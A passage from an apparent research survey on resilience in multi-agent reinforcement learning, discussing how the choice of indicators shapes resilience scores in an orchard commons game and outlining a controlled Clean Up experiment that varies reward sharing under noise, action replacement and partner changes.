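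### How the choice of indicators changes the score

Groups of people left more apples and trees than groups of GPT-4 agents, but the two were similar in equality and in how often they ate. The size of the human advantage therefore depends on which indicators the score includes.

Suppose group A scores 0.9 on all four indicators, while group B scores 0.3 on apples and trees and 0.9 on equality and eating. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern matches the experiment.

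| Indicators in the score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Apples, trees, equality, eating | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Apples, equality, eating | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Equality, eating | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Apples, trees | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Apples and trees overlap as measures of damage, because a dead tree grows no apples. Using both would count much of the same damage twice, but without either one, the results would not show that group B is running out of food.

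When Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues later learned rewards for the orchard, they replaced the tree-count indicator with the amount each agent had eaten. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those of the two earlier studies, although all three use the word "resilience". A tester should choose the indicators before seeing any results, publish each one separately, and recalculate the score with each left out in turn. At least one indicator should measure what the agents obtain, because a group can preserve every apple by eating none.

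### Varying only the reward

Nobody can yet say how much a conflict of interest reduces robustness, because studies of the two settings differ in almost every other respect.

| | Shared-reward studies | Mixed-motive studies |
|---|---|---|
| Typical tasks | Robot control, power grids, simulated battles | Shared orchards, polluted rivers, repeated dilemmas |
| Typical perturbations | Noise or attacks on observations and actions | Vanishing resources, greedy bots, unfamiliar partners |
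| Typical measures | Team return or win rate | Individual returns, depletion, welfare indicators |

No published study appears to vary reward sharing from none to full while keeping the environment and a broad set of perturbations the same. Melting Pot comes closest, but it compares only the two extremes and changes only the partners. Willis and colleagues tested the whole range of sharing, but without perturbations. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) found that individual rewards worked better than a shared one at all five task densities it tested, but it varied the workload and the size of the area, not faults or partners. The orchard experiment with learned rewards kept the perturbations the same, but its hybrid reward also guided agents on how to preserve apples. Qu and colleagues measured SRPO's cross-play in both settings,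 but in different games.

*Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser et al., 2021) found that every method of collaboration it tested made groups more resilient to changes in the environment. The experiment compared ways of collaborating, so it leaves open whether agents with conflicting rewards would choose to collaborate.

Clean Up would be a good environment for a controlled comparison. The reward exchange described earlier, in which $s$ is the fraction each agent keeps, would vary the sharing without changing the group's total. An experimenter could proceed as follows:

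1. **Rewards.** Train separate groups with $s$ = 1, 0.63, 0.45, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.14, from no sharing to full sharing. Start them all from the same single-agent policies, with the same algorithm and amount of training. In their main experiment, Willis and colleagues lowered $s$ step by step within each run, so groups that shared more had also trained longer.
2. **Perturbations.** Add observation noise, replace 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of actions, and slow the growth of apples. Apply the noise and the action replacement to each agent in turn and then to all of them, at the same strength.
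3. **Partners.** Replace one agent with a cleaner, a constant harvester or a reciprocator from a fixed pool, and with agents from separate runs.
4. **Recovery.** Pollute the river suddenly halfway through an episode, then let the episode continue.
5. **Measures.** Calculate every result from the original rewards, before the exchange, and report it both as a raw score and as a change from the same group's baseline.

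The experimenter should run the tests once with frozen policies and once with agents that continue to learn. A frozen agent can respond to a fault only in ways it has already learned, whereas a learning agent may discover that it now gets more reward if it stops cleaning.

Full sharing also makes credit assignment harder, and this difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of incentives. In every group, the experimenter can reduce this problem by training a separate critic for each agent's original reward and weighting the critics' estimates according to $s$. A group with unequal sharing would also be useful, because *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) found that agents learned more general policies in groups whose members valued one another's rewards to different degrees.

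Five training runs per group would be too few. In Willis and colleagues' Clean Up results, groups with a lot of sharing earned a total reward of about 4,300, with a standard deviation of roughly 500 between runs. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two levels of sharing, a study would need about 22 runs at each level. With five runs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20% or more.

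The result is hard to predict. Sharing could protect the group in Clean Up, as it does in the backup game, by giving more agents a reason to clean. But it could also produce a full-time cleaner, as in the recorded game mentioned earlier. Willis and colleagues note that at least two agents must clean at once to reduce pollution. If the others do not step in when the full-time cleaner fails, the group that shares most could have the largest loss. Disturbing each agent in turn would show which effect is stronger.
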